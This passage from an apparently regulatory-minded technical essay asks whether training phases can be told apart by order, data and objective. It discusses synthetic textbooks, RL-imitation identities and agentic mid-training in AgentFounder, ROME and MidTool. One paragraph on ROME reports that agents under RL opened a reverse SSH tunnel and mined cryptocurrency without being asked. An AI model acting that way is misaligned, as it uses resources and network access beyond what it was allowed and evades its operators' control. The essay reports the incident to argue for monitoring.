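The successor, phi-1.5, dropped the second stage. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, generated another 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge, starting from 20,000 chosen topics. They did no instruction tuning, but the model could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation, which they tentatively attribute to the "exercises and answers" in the synthetic textbooks. A version trained only on filtered web data and code scored under 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing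 code to solve them.

Critics doubted the scores, and part of the evidence is in the first paper. To rule out contamination, Gunasekar and colleagues deleted up to 354,000 exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. It still scored 45.1%, ahead of the 41.5% scored by StarCoder, which is twelve times as large. But they also broke the results down by problem. Under the narrowest definition of a resemblance, phi-1 solved 81.7% of the problems that had a close match among the exercises and 26.9% of those that had none, while StarCoder solved 57.7% and 29.0%. The unmatched problems were harder for both models, but phi-1's whole lead came from the matched ones. On 50 unusual problems written by a separate team, with answers graded by GPT-4, the two models were nearly level, at 52% and 51%.

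*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) later tested many models on 1,205 new problems that closely match GSM8K in difficulty. Nearly every phi model did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times its parameters. Memorization therefore seems to explain part of the phi models' performance, but not most of it.

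In a blog post on phi-1.5, Pratyush Maini objected to calling the model "not instruction fine-tuned". Microsoft's own notes recommend it for question-and-answer, chat and code formats, so its pretraining data very probably contained a lot of text in those formats. If so, the description is accurate about the stages of training but misleading, because a reader will take it as a statement about the data. Maini also found that phi-1.5 was narrow. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was on average 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, a web-trained model of about the same size. It also did worse than another small web-trained model at explaining internet slang, which suggests that its abilities depended heavily on which topics Microsoft had chosen.

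Few developers now rely on textbooks written from scratch. Later phi models used web data again, as *It's All Training* (2026) notes, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a general shift to having small models rephrase existing web pages, which covers a wider range of material for less money. Synthetic textbooks have also changed phase. Microsoft used them for pretraining, while the full title of *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes them as data for mid-training.

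### Rewritten web text in 2026

Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) shows how routine it has become to mix natural and synthetic data in the same phase. The model went through general pretraining on 17.5 trillion tokens, then a separate final stage on reasoning and agentic data. Yandex divides the general pretraining corpus into natural data, semi-synthetic data such as rewritten web pages, and fully synthetic tasks with solutions.

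For mathematics, Yandex filtered the web down to 177 billion tokens, selected roughly 18 billion of them, and had a model rewrite each selected document in 19 formats, which yielded 115 billion tokens. Four of the formats are problems with answers, from primary school to university level. Seven are conversations, for example between a teacher and a student or between two professors. Another seven retell the page in forms such as a textbook passage, lecture notes or a blog post, and the last extracts the key concepts and statements. In small-scale experiments, the rewritten text raised scores on every mathematics benchmark by 3 to 10 points, most consistently after all the models had been through the same SFT.

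For programming, Yandex added 200 billion tokens of rewritten text to 245 billion of original web text. The rewrites came in seven formats, all expository prose. With SFT held fixed, they raised the FixEval score by 14.7 points and most other benchmark scores by less.

Yandex does not name the model that wrote the rewrites. It was very likely post-trained, since a request to turn a page into a lesson is an instruction. GPT-3.5 was post-trained when it wrote the phi textbooks, and Patel and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models. Cheng and colleagues' synthesizer began as a base model but had also been fine-tuned. In each case, a model learned task formats in later training, and its output carried them into another model's pretraining corpus.

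Training on these formats can leave visible habits in a model. Yandex also tried adding question–answer pairs from generative search, in which a model answers a query from the pages it retrieves. The answers followed fixed patterns. For example, answers about a person's age gave the age, then the date of birth and, if the person was dead, the date of death. The pretrained model picked up this pattern and also became inconsistent in how it interpreted questions. If the prompt mentioned that Pushkin was born in 1799, the model answered questions about the ages of other dead writers with their years of birth, but still gave correct ages for living ones. When the example in the prompt contained no dates, it gave ages for everyone. Yandex then reworded the pairs in different styles and settings, and the problem disappeared in the cases it checked. It checked only a handful, but they show that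 pretraining data can determine the form of an answer, which people usually attribute to SFT.

*It's All Training*, by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, removes the separate phases. The researchers trained models in a single stage, with no SFT or RL, on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of generated questions, reasoning and answers based on some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they trained two models of the same design, with 600 million parameters, one on a Wikipedia corpus and the other on educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until after a short post-training stage, which added about 0.2% to the compute. The SYNTH model could do so without post-training. It also scored higher than both post-trained models, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. SYNTH contains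 multiple-choice questions, which may account for part of its lead on the multiple-choice tasks.

### Three words a rule might use

The kind of data therefore affects what a model can do. But a regulator who wanted to treat task data as post-training wherever it appears would have to define task data. The obvious criteria, whether text is synthetic, instruction-formatted or curated, would each include some text that teaches no particular task and miss some that does.

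A rule for "synthetic" data would cover Yandex's encyclopedia-style rewrites of programming pages, which give the same facts as the original and contain no tasks for the reader. It would also cover any machine-written page that a crawler picked up, whether or not the developer knew. It would miss an exam paper with worked solutions written by a teacher, and most of the reading-comprehension sets that went into the synthesizer. The FineInstructions pairs could be classified either way, because a model assembled them but at least four-fifths of each answer is copied from web documents, many of which people wrote. If the rule defined synthetic text as mostly machine-written, it would exempt more than a billion instruction pairs.

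The format of the text is closer to what the rule is meant to capture, and a program can search for it. But web crawls are full of quizzes, lists of frequently asked questions and question-and-answer forum threads. Pretraining corpora contained these long before anyone tuned a model on instructions, so the test would flag almost every corpus as containing post-training data. It could also easily miss the phi-1 exercises, which raised the model's score from 29% to 50.6% but look like well-commented Python files, with no question marks or chat markers. A developer can also remove the format on purpose. Yandex did roughly this when it reworded its question–answer pairs, for reasons unrelated to any rule, and the model's answers improved.

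"Curated" works worst as a test, because every serious developer now selects its pretraining text. The phi-1 filter kept about a sixth of the available code. Yandex selects web pages with a series of classifiers, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Under this test, hardly any current model would have had a pretraining phase. The test could also miss task data that nobody selected. Cheng and colleagues sampled web texts at random, ran their synthesizer on them, and left checking its output to future work, even though GPT-4 judged only 77.5% of a sample of the general responses to be accurate. If a regulator counted building a synthesizer as curation, almost anything a developer does to its data would count too.

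Combining the tests changes which data they misclassify. A rule for data that is both synthetic and instruction-formatted would exempt the forum thread and the encyclopedia article, but also the teacher's exam paper. A search for question formats would still miss the phi-1 exercises. A rule for data with either property would cover both the exercises and the forum thread.

Even if a regulator could label every document correctly, it would still have to decide what share of a phase's data must be instruction pairs or task examples for the phase to count as post-training. Generated pairs made up about a tenth of the tokens in Cheng and colleagues' runs from scratch, while task examples make up essentially all of SYNTH, the dataset used to train the PleIAs models. If the threshold were half, Cheng and colleagues' runs would count as pretraining, and the PleIAs models would be classified as post-trained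 but never pretrained.

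## Training objective as a mark of a phase: reinforcement learning and recorded successes

Order, settings and data don't cleanly separate the phases, so a rule on agentic reinforcement learning (RL) would probably have to refer to the training objective, the quantity that the updates raise or lower. Next-token prediction is usually described as making a model imitate text, and RL as making it do more of whatever earned a reward. Training on recorded successes lies somewhere between these two main objectives, and a single step of it can move the parameters in exactly the direction that RL would.

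### One loss for three phases

All training by imitation minimizes the masked loss from the date-bug example, which is the average of −log p over the tokens with mask 1. Only the text and the mask, both chosen by the developer, can change from phase to phase.

| Training | Text | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | 1 on every token |
| Mid-training on trajectories | Agent trajectories mixed with other documents | 1 on every token, or 0 on tool replies |
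| SFT on trajectories | Agent trajectories | 1 on the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers, 0 elsewhere |

*From Novice to Expert* (2024), a paper on training agents, uses the mask in the last row. Setting the mask to 1 everywhere gives the loss that Yao, Zhang and colleagues use for agentic continual pretraining in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They say that agentic SFT has the same objective and that the two stages differ in their data and purpose. In their account, continual pretraining supplies broad knowledge, planning and tool use, while SFT teaches which actions to take and how to carry them out. A rule could hardly use that difference to separate the stages, because one record of an agent fixing the date bug can serve both purposes.

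Zhang, Geng and colleagues describe even ordinary pretraining as behaviour cloning, the reinforcement learning term for learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. On that view, a model pretrained on an agent's trajectories is learning to copy that agent, whatever its developer calls the phase.

### From reward to imitation

The link to RL takes a few lines of algebra. Let R(τ) be 1 if an attempt τ passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let p_θ(τ) be the probability that the attempt occurs when a model with parameters θ works on the task. The success rate is

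ρ(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. RL changes θ in the direction that raises ρ fastest, which is its gradient ∇ρ. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇ρ = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)

Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out. What remains is the probability of success times an average over the successful attempts:

∇ρ = ρ × E[∇log p_θ(τ) | R(τ) = 1]

SFT on the successful attempts follows the same average, so the two methods move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. Russo (2026) proves this as a lemma in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an equivalent theorem.

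The same algebra explains the loss mask. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it wrote and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves only the tokens the model wrote, which are the ones with mask 1 in ordinary SFT.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at the date bug and 200 pass. The table shows the weight each attempt's log-likelihood gradient gets in one update.

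| Update | Each of the 200 successes | Each of the 800 failures |
|---|---|---|
| RL without a baseline | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 0 |
| SFT on the successes | 1/200 = 0.005 | 0 |
| RL with a baseline of 0.2 | 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 | −0.2/1,000 = −0.0002 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of five, which is one divided by the success rate. With plain gradient steps, RL at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would change each parameter by the same amount as SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

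With several tasks, the match depends on how the developer assembles the data. Suppose 500 of the attempts were at the date bug and 180 passed, while the other 500 were at a harder bug and 20 passed. Pooling all 200 successes keeps the RL direction, with nine-tenths of the weight on the easier bug. Giving both bugs equal weight changes the direction, because the update then raises the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the average success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* builds an algorithm on equal weighting, still using fresh attempts, and reports that it beat standard RL methods on every model and task tested.

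Developers used filtered imitation long before anyone worked out these identities in full. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) already put SFT, RL and rejection sampling fine-tuning into one framework and distinguished them by the source of the data, the reward and the weight on each example. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers to each question, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Russo notes that this has become a core part of post-training.

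### What the identity leaves out

The equality holds for one update, and only if the attempts came from the model as it was just before that update. Russo describes a procedure that freezes a copy of the model, collects its successes and takes N training steps on them before collecting more. With N = 1, this is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. With a larger N, every step after the first trains the model on successes from an earlier version of itself.

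How much a developer loses by never collecting new attempts depends partly on how much luck affects the results. Russo's example amounts to a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5%. A player who picks each half the time and then imitates their own winning pulls will choose the better machine 50.5% of the time. This raises their win rate from 50% to 50.005%, a rise of 1% of the possible gain. Each further round on fresh pulls multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by about 1.02, so the player needs roughly 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

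The date bug is a more favourable case. If the tests and the sandbox behave identically every time, a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of successful attempts would always pass. Real models reproduce 200 examples only roughly, and they also have to fix bugs that the examples don't cover.

Failures matter less than the table suggests. The baseline in its last row makes the update push probability away from failed attempts, but it doesn't change the average update over many batches, because the gradients of log p over all of a model's attempts average to zero. The baseline's main benefit is a less noisy estimate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that when a developer reuses old data, failed attempts can make a model fail catastrophically, and that deleting them keeps training stable. Learning from failures also doesn't require a policy gradient. *NFT* (2025) uses a maximum-likelihood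 loss to train on both right and wrong answers, by building an implicit model of the wrong ones.

Exploration is a more serious omission. If none of the 1,000 attempts passes, both gradients are zero and the model learns nothing from either method. Once a few pass, RL changes what the model tries next, so the following batch may contain solutions the original model would almost never have written. A fixed set of recordings cannot gain new solutions this way. Russo adds that even repeated rounds of imitating successes could stall, because nothing in the procedure forces the model to try anything new.

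But a developer can make the recordings after exploration ends, as Yandex did when it reused trajectories from AliceAI's own RL runs. The recordings can also come from a stronger model and show behaviour that the student would not have found by itself. In that case the identity no longer applies, because the student is copying another agent rather than following its own policy gradient.

*CUA-Master* (2026) uses both approaches to train agents that operate computers. The developers run several rounds of SFT on verified trajectories, adding new ones each time, and then switch to RL in live computer environments "to break through the capability plateau". They evidently expected RL to produce better long-horizon decisions and more robust execution than filtered imitation had.

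### On-policy and off-policy training

Training on fresh attempts, sampled from the model's current parameters, is called on-policy. Off-policy training uses attempts from any other source, such as people, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organize the field of post-training around this distinction, on the grounds that the source of the attempts often matters more than the mathematical form of the loss. The source determines which situations a model trains on, and therefore which of its own mistakes training can correct.

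Under this scheme, the 200 recorded successes are on-policy for the first update and off-policy from the second onward. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, is off-policy if the student copies the teacher's outputs and on-policy if the teacher supplies targets for the student's own attempts. Zhao and colleagues confine their survey to post-training, but the distinction does not depend on the phase, so a rule could apply it to mid-training too.

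In practice, however, most RL is only partly on-policy, because generating responses is slow and developers get several updates out of each batch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls this common practice and tests batches of up to 8,192 responses, the largest split into eight updates of 1,024 each. Only the first of the eight uses responses from the current parameters. Training stayed stable only with safeguards such as clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model away from the version that produced the responses. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) adds that most RL software trains on responses generated several updates earlier.

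Studies disagree on how much this harms performance. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell with all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. The paper's token-by-token check still accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as effectively on-policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* used very stale rollouts with a modified algorithm, and matched or beat the standard method on four of five models. Neither result suggests a natural cutoff. A rule that defined RL by fresh attempts would have to set a maximum age in updates, and developers could probably adapt their algorithms to any limit.

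### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Some researchers have also used RL on pretraining text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. Given the text "a century year must also divide by", the model writes out its reasoning and then predicts what follows. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 if not. A smaller model first filters out tokens that are easy to guess.

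The experiment was small by pretraining standards. It used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions and ran for 1,000 steps, each with 256 contexts and eight attempts per context, for a total of about two million attempts. On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose to 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted directly. After both models received further RL on mathematics problems, the new model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7%. But the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason from another model's outputs, so the "pre-training" came after a form of post-training, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

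NVIDIA's version starts from base models. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought before predicting a token, and reward the thought by how much it helps:

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. The method needs no answer key, so it works on any document. Training includes no ordinary next-token loss. The mask is 0 for all of the document's tokens, and the model is trained only on its own thoughts, with weights that depend on the reward.

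Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP on a billion input tokens, against 30.9% after ordinary continued pretraining on the same tokens. After identical SFT and RL, the scores were 42.5% and 39.9%. The researchers also took a checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model at 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP for only 250 million tokens. It scored 61.3%, while the version trained normally on all 20 trillion tokens scored 42.8%. Post-training then cut this lead from 18.5 points to 2.8, so it would probably have supplied most of the gain anyway.

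The method uses a lot of compute per input token, because the model writes up to 16 thoughts of as many as 2,048 tokens for each prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues calculate that RLP on 170 million input tokens uses as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. At equal compute, RLP still scored higher than ordinary training, 43.4% to 38.0%. A regulator who applied the 6 × N × D estimate to the input tokens would understate the compute about 35-fold.

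Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early RL can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and ran RL on each with mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL. The earliest results are fragile, since some runs on checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve and the headline figures exclude them. RL alone was less effective on harder problems, where mixing 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text into pretraining increased its gains more than quadrupling the model's size did.

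Bansal and colleagues also compared RL with imitation (SFT) on the same questions. RL beat SFT on single attempts when SFT had one worked solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT beat RL at getting at least one of 8 or 32 attempts right, and SFT followed by RL was best on single attempts. The solutions came from an existing dataset rather than the model itself, so this is not a direct test of recorded successes, but the results suggest that a large and varied collection of recordings can replace some of what a model would otherwise learn from its own attempts.

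Their last experiment is the hardest to fit into a phase-based rule. They averaged an RL gradient and an SFT gradient in the same update, so there was no point where SFT ended and RL began. Among the methods limited to one worked solution per problem, this gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

### The parts of "reinforcement learning" that a rule can define

A definition can specify a procedure in which a model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, the developer updates the same model by weighting the attempts according to their scores, and the updated model makes the next attempts. RLP and Reinforcement Pre-Training both fit this description, so the definition would cover them regardless of the phase their developers assign them to. Neither trains an agent in the usual sense, because each episode ends after one prediction. For agentic RL, Zhang,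 Geng and colleagues require more than one step and an environment that the model's actions can query or change. Adding those conditions would limit the definition to agentic RL.

The use of a reward does not by itself distinguish reinforcement learning from pretraining. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Diversity or Precision?* that ordinary next-token prediction is already a policy gradient with one-step episodes. The implied reward is 0 for a wrong token and 1 divided by the model's probability for the right one. A right token with probability 0.05 gets a reward of 20, and since the model would pick it one time in twenty, the expected update is exactly that of the usual loss. They then changed the reward during pretraining and mid-training. In the setting that worked best, a right token with probability 0.5 gets a reward of about 2.3 instead of 2. Anyone writing a rule on "training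 to maximize a reward" would have to decide whether that adjustment turned pretraining into RL.

People want to regulate RL because it makes a model more likely to do what succeeds, but a definition of RL cannot precisely capture that effect. Suppose a developer has a model make 1,000 attempts, keeps the 200 that pass and adds them to a mid-training corpus. A definition that requires repeated fresh attempts would exclude this, even though the first update on those 200 could be identical to an RL step. A definition that counts a single round would include it, along with all rejection sampling fine-tuning, but the developer could then avoid the definition by having a different model make the attempts.

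CUA-Master shows how fine that last distinction can be. Each round of its SFT restarts from the same base checkpoint and uses all the verified trajectories collected so far, so the model in training may be learning from attempts by models fine-tuned from that checkpoint in earlier rounds. Whether those count as its own attempts depends on how "own" is defined. A rule could avoid the question by covering any data that a developer selected for successful outcomes, whatever loss the developer then used.

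## Agent trajectories in continual pretraining and mid-training

A developer can put the 200 successful repairs of the date bug into a mid-training corpus as easily as into an SFT set. Several developers now train on agentic data before post-training, some on hundreds of billions of tokens. They did so to build better agents, with no rule to avoid, and they published their methods. Their reports are therefore good evidence on whether agentic data works this early and on how broadly developers use the word "agentic".

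### Why Alibaba's researchers moved agentic training forward

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, built a deep research agent called AgentFounder. Such agents answer hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code over many steps. The researchers added a stage they call "agentic continual pre-training" between pretraining and post-training.

On BrowseComp, a set of questions that take persistent browsing to answer, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%, while the open models WebSailor, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 12.0%, 26.4% and 30.0%. Su and colleagues attribute this gap to the base models. An agent working on a research question can choose among a vast number of searches and pages, and no SFT set covers more than a few of the possible routes. Trajectories are long, and it is often unclear which next step is correct, so SFT and RL tend to teach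 a model to repeat particular routes. A general-purpose base model also lacks established patterns of tool use, so post-training must teach these while also teaching the model to match expert demonstrations. The researchers think these two goals conflict.

The gap is weak evidence for this diagnosis, because the models differ in much besides their base. Su and colleagues also mention in a footnote that GLM-4.5's mid-training already included synthetic agent trajectories, yet the model scored about half as much as OpenAI's system. Their own experiments are a better test of the diagnosis.

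### Making agentic data without running tools

Recording hundreds of billions of tokens of real agent runs would mean paying for an enormous number of web searches. Su and colleagues avoid this cost with two methods that generate the data without running any tools.

The first, "first-order action synthesis", starts from ordinary documents, such as web pages, Wikipedia articles and search results from earlier agent runs. A model rewrites them as short statements and files each one under the person, place or thing it concerns. In the paper's example, the entry for Paris includes the Louvre's visitor numbers, a bedbug outbreak in 2023 and Airbus's orders at the 2025 Paris Air Show. A model then combines the statements into a question that asks, without naming the city, which buyer at the air show placed as many firm orders as options. The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.

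The researchers turn such questions into planning data and reasoning data. For planning, a model analyses the question and writes the first tool call it would make. The record ends there, and the call is never run. Su and colleagues justify this by reporting that the quality of an agent's first step correlates strongly with whether it finishes the task. A second model then filters the plans by judging whether each call would probably find the facts needed. About half of the generated plans were sound. The filter removed 43.5% of all plans, and 82% of those left were sound.

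For reasoning, a model splits the question into parts and guesses an answer from memory. It then receives the relevant statements and corrects its guess. The researchers keep the text if the final answer is right.

The other method, "high-order action synthesis", reuses real trajectories, including ones discarded during post-training. At each step of an old trajectory, a model writes several alternatives to what the agent did. The new text lists these alternatives and the original action in random order, then adds a line such as "I will choose option 3" and the tool's original reply. The last line states whether the attempt succeeded. For the date bug, one step might list opening dates.py, searching the project for "leap" and running the tests. With N alternatives at each of K steps, the text contains (N + 1) × K possible actions, of which the agent carried out only K.

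Su and colleagues note that RL and rejection sampling generate large numbers of trajectories that developers use once or discard. Their method turns these trajectories into pretraining text for another model.

### AgentFounder's stages, scores and ablations

Su and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba. They trained it first on about 200 billion tokens, mostly first-order data, in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and then on 100 billion tokens, mostly high-order data, in sequences of up to 128,000. Their formula sums the ordinary next-token loss over every token. After that, they used supervised fine-tuning on conversations and agent trajectories.

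The finished model scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 but behind OpenAI's Deep Research. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, it scored 43.3%, below DeepSeek-V3.1's 49.2%. It reached 72.8% on the text questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 31.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

These scores combine the effects of both kinds of training. To separate them, the researchers gave the original Qwen base model the same SFT, and made the comparison with three different SFT sets. The agentic stage raised the average over the two BrowseComp versions, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam by 5.8, 6.1 and 6.5 points. It added 4.5 to 14.3 points on the English BrowseComp. The gains on GAIA were smaller, and one of them, 1.0 point, is a single question out of 103.

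The agentic stage therefore seems to help regardless of which SFT follows. But the experiment lacks a control in which the Qwen model trains on the same amount of ordinary text. First-order data consists largely of rewritten web knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from extra facts or from more training.

Ablations with 50 billion tokens give some idea of which data mattered. The table shows single-attempt scores after the same SFT.

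| Continual pretraining data | BrowseComp, English (%) | BrowseComp, Chinese (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 |
| First-order only | 31.4 | 37.0 | 72.8 |
| First-order and high-order | 31.4 | 40.1 | 69.9 |

Most of the gain came from text in which no tool ran, and adding the expanded trajectories had no consistent effect. The smaller differences may well be noise, since a run in another ablation that seems to have had the same data and SFT as the last row scored 34.3% on the Chinese benchmark instead of 40.1%. In that ablation, a second stage with full-length sequences also added 2.9 to 4.1 points over a single stage that truncated long trajectories.

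Over 315 billion tokens, the average chance of solving a task in three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, and 3.8 of those 8 percentage points came in the first 15 billion tokens. Nearly half of the benefit came from the first 5% of the data, which is another reason not to rely on a token threshold.

### From pull requests to agent runs in ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open model that several teams at Alibaba built for software and terminal work. ROME also starts from a Qwen3 model, but its agentic continual pretraining is much longer, at about 800 billion tokens.

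The first 500 billion or so tokens contain few agent trajectories. The developers collected about a million GitHub repositories, matched closed bug reports with the merged pull requests that fixed them, and turned each pair into several tasks. For the date bug, the model might get the complaint and a list of files, and have to name the file that needs changing. In another task it gets the file and writes the edit, and in a third it gets the corrected code and writes tests for it. A larger model supplied reasoning for the answers, and the developers kept only samples that closely matched the real fix.

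This stage also includes multi-turn examples made from code review. A reviewer's comment becomes the feedback and the programmer's next commit becomes the response, so a discussion between two people reads like an agent adjusting to its environment. The rest of the data includes mathematics, logic puzzles and written demonstrations of tool use.

The next 300 billion tokens are full agent trajectories, generated by stronger models, including Claude and Qwen3-Coder-480B, as they worked on tasks in sandboxes such as file systems and simulated web shops. The developers included failed attempts with corrections as well as successes so that ROME would learn to recover from errors.

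As with GLM-4.5, the learning rate does not show where ROME's data changes. Both stages use next-token prediction, a batch size of 32 million tokens and a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The only setting the developers report changing is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

After SFT and RL, ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores are for the finished model, so they do not show how much continual pretraining contributed.

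Alibaba Cloud's firewall also flagged suspicious traffic from the project's training servers, which the developers traced to episodes in which an agent was running code. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside machine in. The developers also found that agents had used the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for this, and the tasks did not require it. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under RL optimization.

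If they are right, the incident supports monitoring RL. But in ROME's pipeline, a model reaches RL only after continual pretraining and SFT. If the agent had gone through those stages, it may have learned how to open tunnels well before RL gave it an incentive to do so.

### Pull requests, simulated tools and reconstructed searches

Two other projects build on software repair. Kimi-Dev, a 2025 coding model from Moonshot AI, uses "agentless" training, in which the model practises separate steps such as finding a faulty file and editing it. Its developers argue that these skills carry over when the model later learns to work as an agent. daVinci-Dev (2026) combines the two approaches. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the daVinci-Dev corpus is public and contains 73.1 billion tokens of GitHub pull requests and synthesized data, including agent trajectories. Other developers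 can therefore add agentic data to their own mid-training without running an agent.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces working tools with simulated ones. Language models invented 73,883 tools in 100 fields, such as finance and e-commerce, and a model then simulated each tool's responses. If an agent tries to book a seat on a full flight, the simulator checks the flight's stored state and replies that no seat is available. It responded correctly about 97% of the time in manual and automatic checks.

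The researchers then ran an agent based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B on tasks with these tools, and trained small Qwen3 base models on the resulting trajectories with next-token loss. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 58.3% to 65.1% on ACEBench, a test of tool use, and from 43.2% to 53.8% on a set of user-contributed function calls from another benchmark. They compared it only with the original base model, which had not been trained on the format, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with tool calls. Castellani and colleagues call this mid-training, but they tested the models directly afterwards, with no post-training in between, and another team could call the same procedure SFT.

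Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025) includes agentic data in a model's original pretraining. The developers trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, from scratch on roughly 11 trillion tokens in four stages, and they count all four as pretraining. Trajectories make up about 60% of the data in the last stage, called "Agentic Mid-training". The developers wanted to know whether a small model could acquire agentic ability in pretraining instead of having it added later.

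The developers made 200 billion tokens of trajectories, including 70 billion on code and 60 billion on research. They built some of the research trajectories backwards from a finished academic paper or court decision, generating searches that gradually lead to the sources it cites. The result looks like the work of a researcher who found each source in turn, but the document's author may have found them quite differently.

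For code, the developers branch existing trajectories at the points where an agent edits a file or runs a test. In a successful attempt, they add an alternative at each of these points. In a failed attempt, they add a new action at the first such point and cut the rest. They do this because copying only complete successes could narrow the model's choices too early.

The corpus also includes 20 billion tokens of mathematical trajectories, in which a model plans a solution, carries out the steps and checks them. The developers acknowledge that these lack the explicit feedback from an environment found in code or search trajectories, but include them because agents need to plan, act and reflect elsewhere too. Another 25 billion tokens are ordinary reasoning that a model reorganized under the headings analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary.

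### Converted documents in MidTool

Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Washington, Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, tested several kinds of agentic data while keeping later training the same. Their corpus for general tool use has 20.3 billion tokens. About 53% is web pages, PDFs and code that they filtered for technical content. Another 38% is synthetic. A model looks for signs that one of those documents describes a tool or procedure, such as a command with its options, and then writes questions, tool calls or a complete interaction from it. The remaining 9% is what they call native trajectories, some written by models from the specifications of real tools and some recorded from agents in synthetic environments.

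They mid-trained Qwen3-4B-Base on different parts of this corpus and then gave every version identical SFT. They also trained a version on 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's general mid-training data, a control that AgentFounder lacked. BFCL tests function calls, τ²-Bench tests an agent serving simulated customers, and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers.

| Mid-training data | BFCL (%) | τ²-Bench, one attempt (%) | MCP-Universe, tasks passed (%) |
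|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3's general data | 43.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Filtered documents | 42.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Filtered documents and native trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Filtered documents and converted text | 44.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Full corpus | 50.3 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

More training on general data accounts for about a third of the full corpus's gain on BFCL and none of its gain on the other two benchmarks. This makes it more likely that agentic data also contributed to AgentFounder's performance, although that model was larger and had a different purpose.

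Native trajectories raised the BFCL score but halved the τ²-Bench score compared with no mid-training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that recorded actions teach precise function calls, while converted documents teach a model to work out what an unfamiliar tool requires. Only the full corpus improved every measure. Their explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the partial versions presumably had fewer tokens and the MCP-Universe pass rates are so low that they depend on a handful of tasks.

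The gains from mid-training remained after RL. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% on BFCL with mid-training, SFT and RL, compared with 39.5% with only SFT and RL. But every version in the main experiments scored zero on MCP-Universe's web search tasks. General tool-use data did not give these small models the persistence that AgentFounder's corpus was designed to teach, so a developer who wants a particular kind of agent probably has to include data for it.

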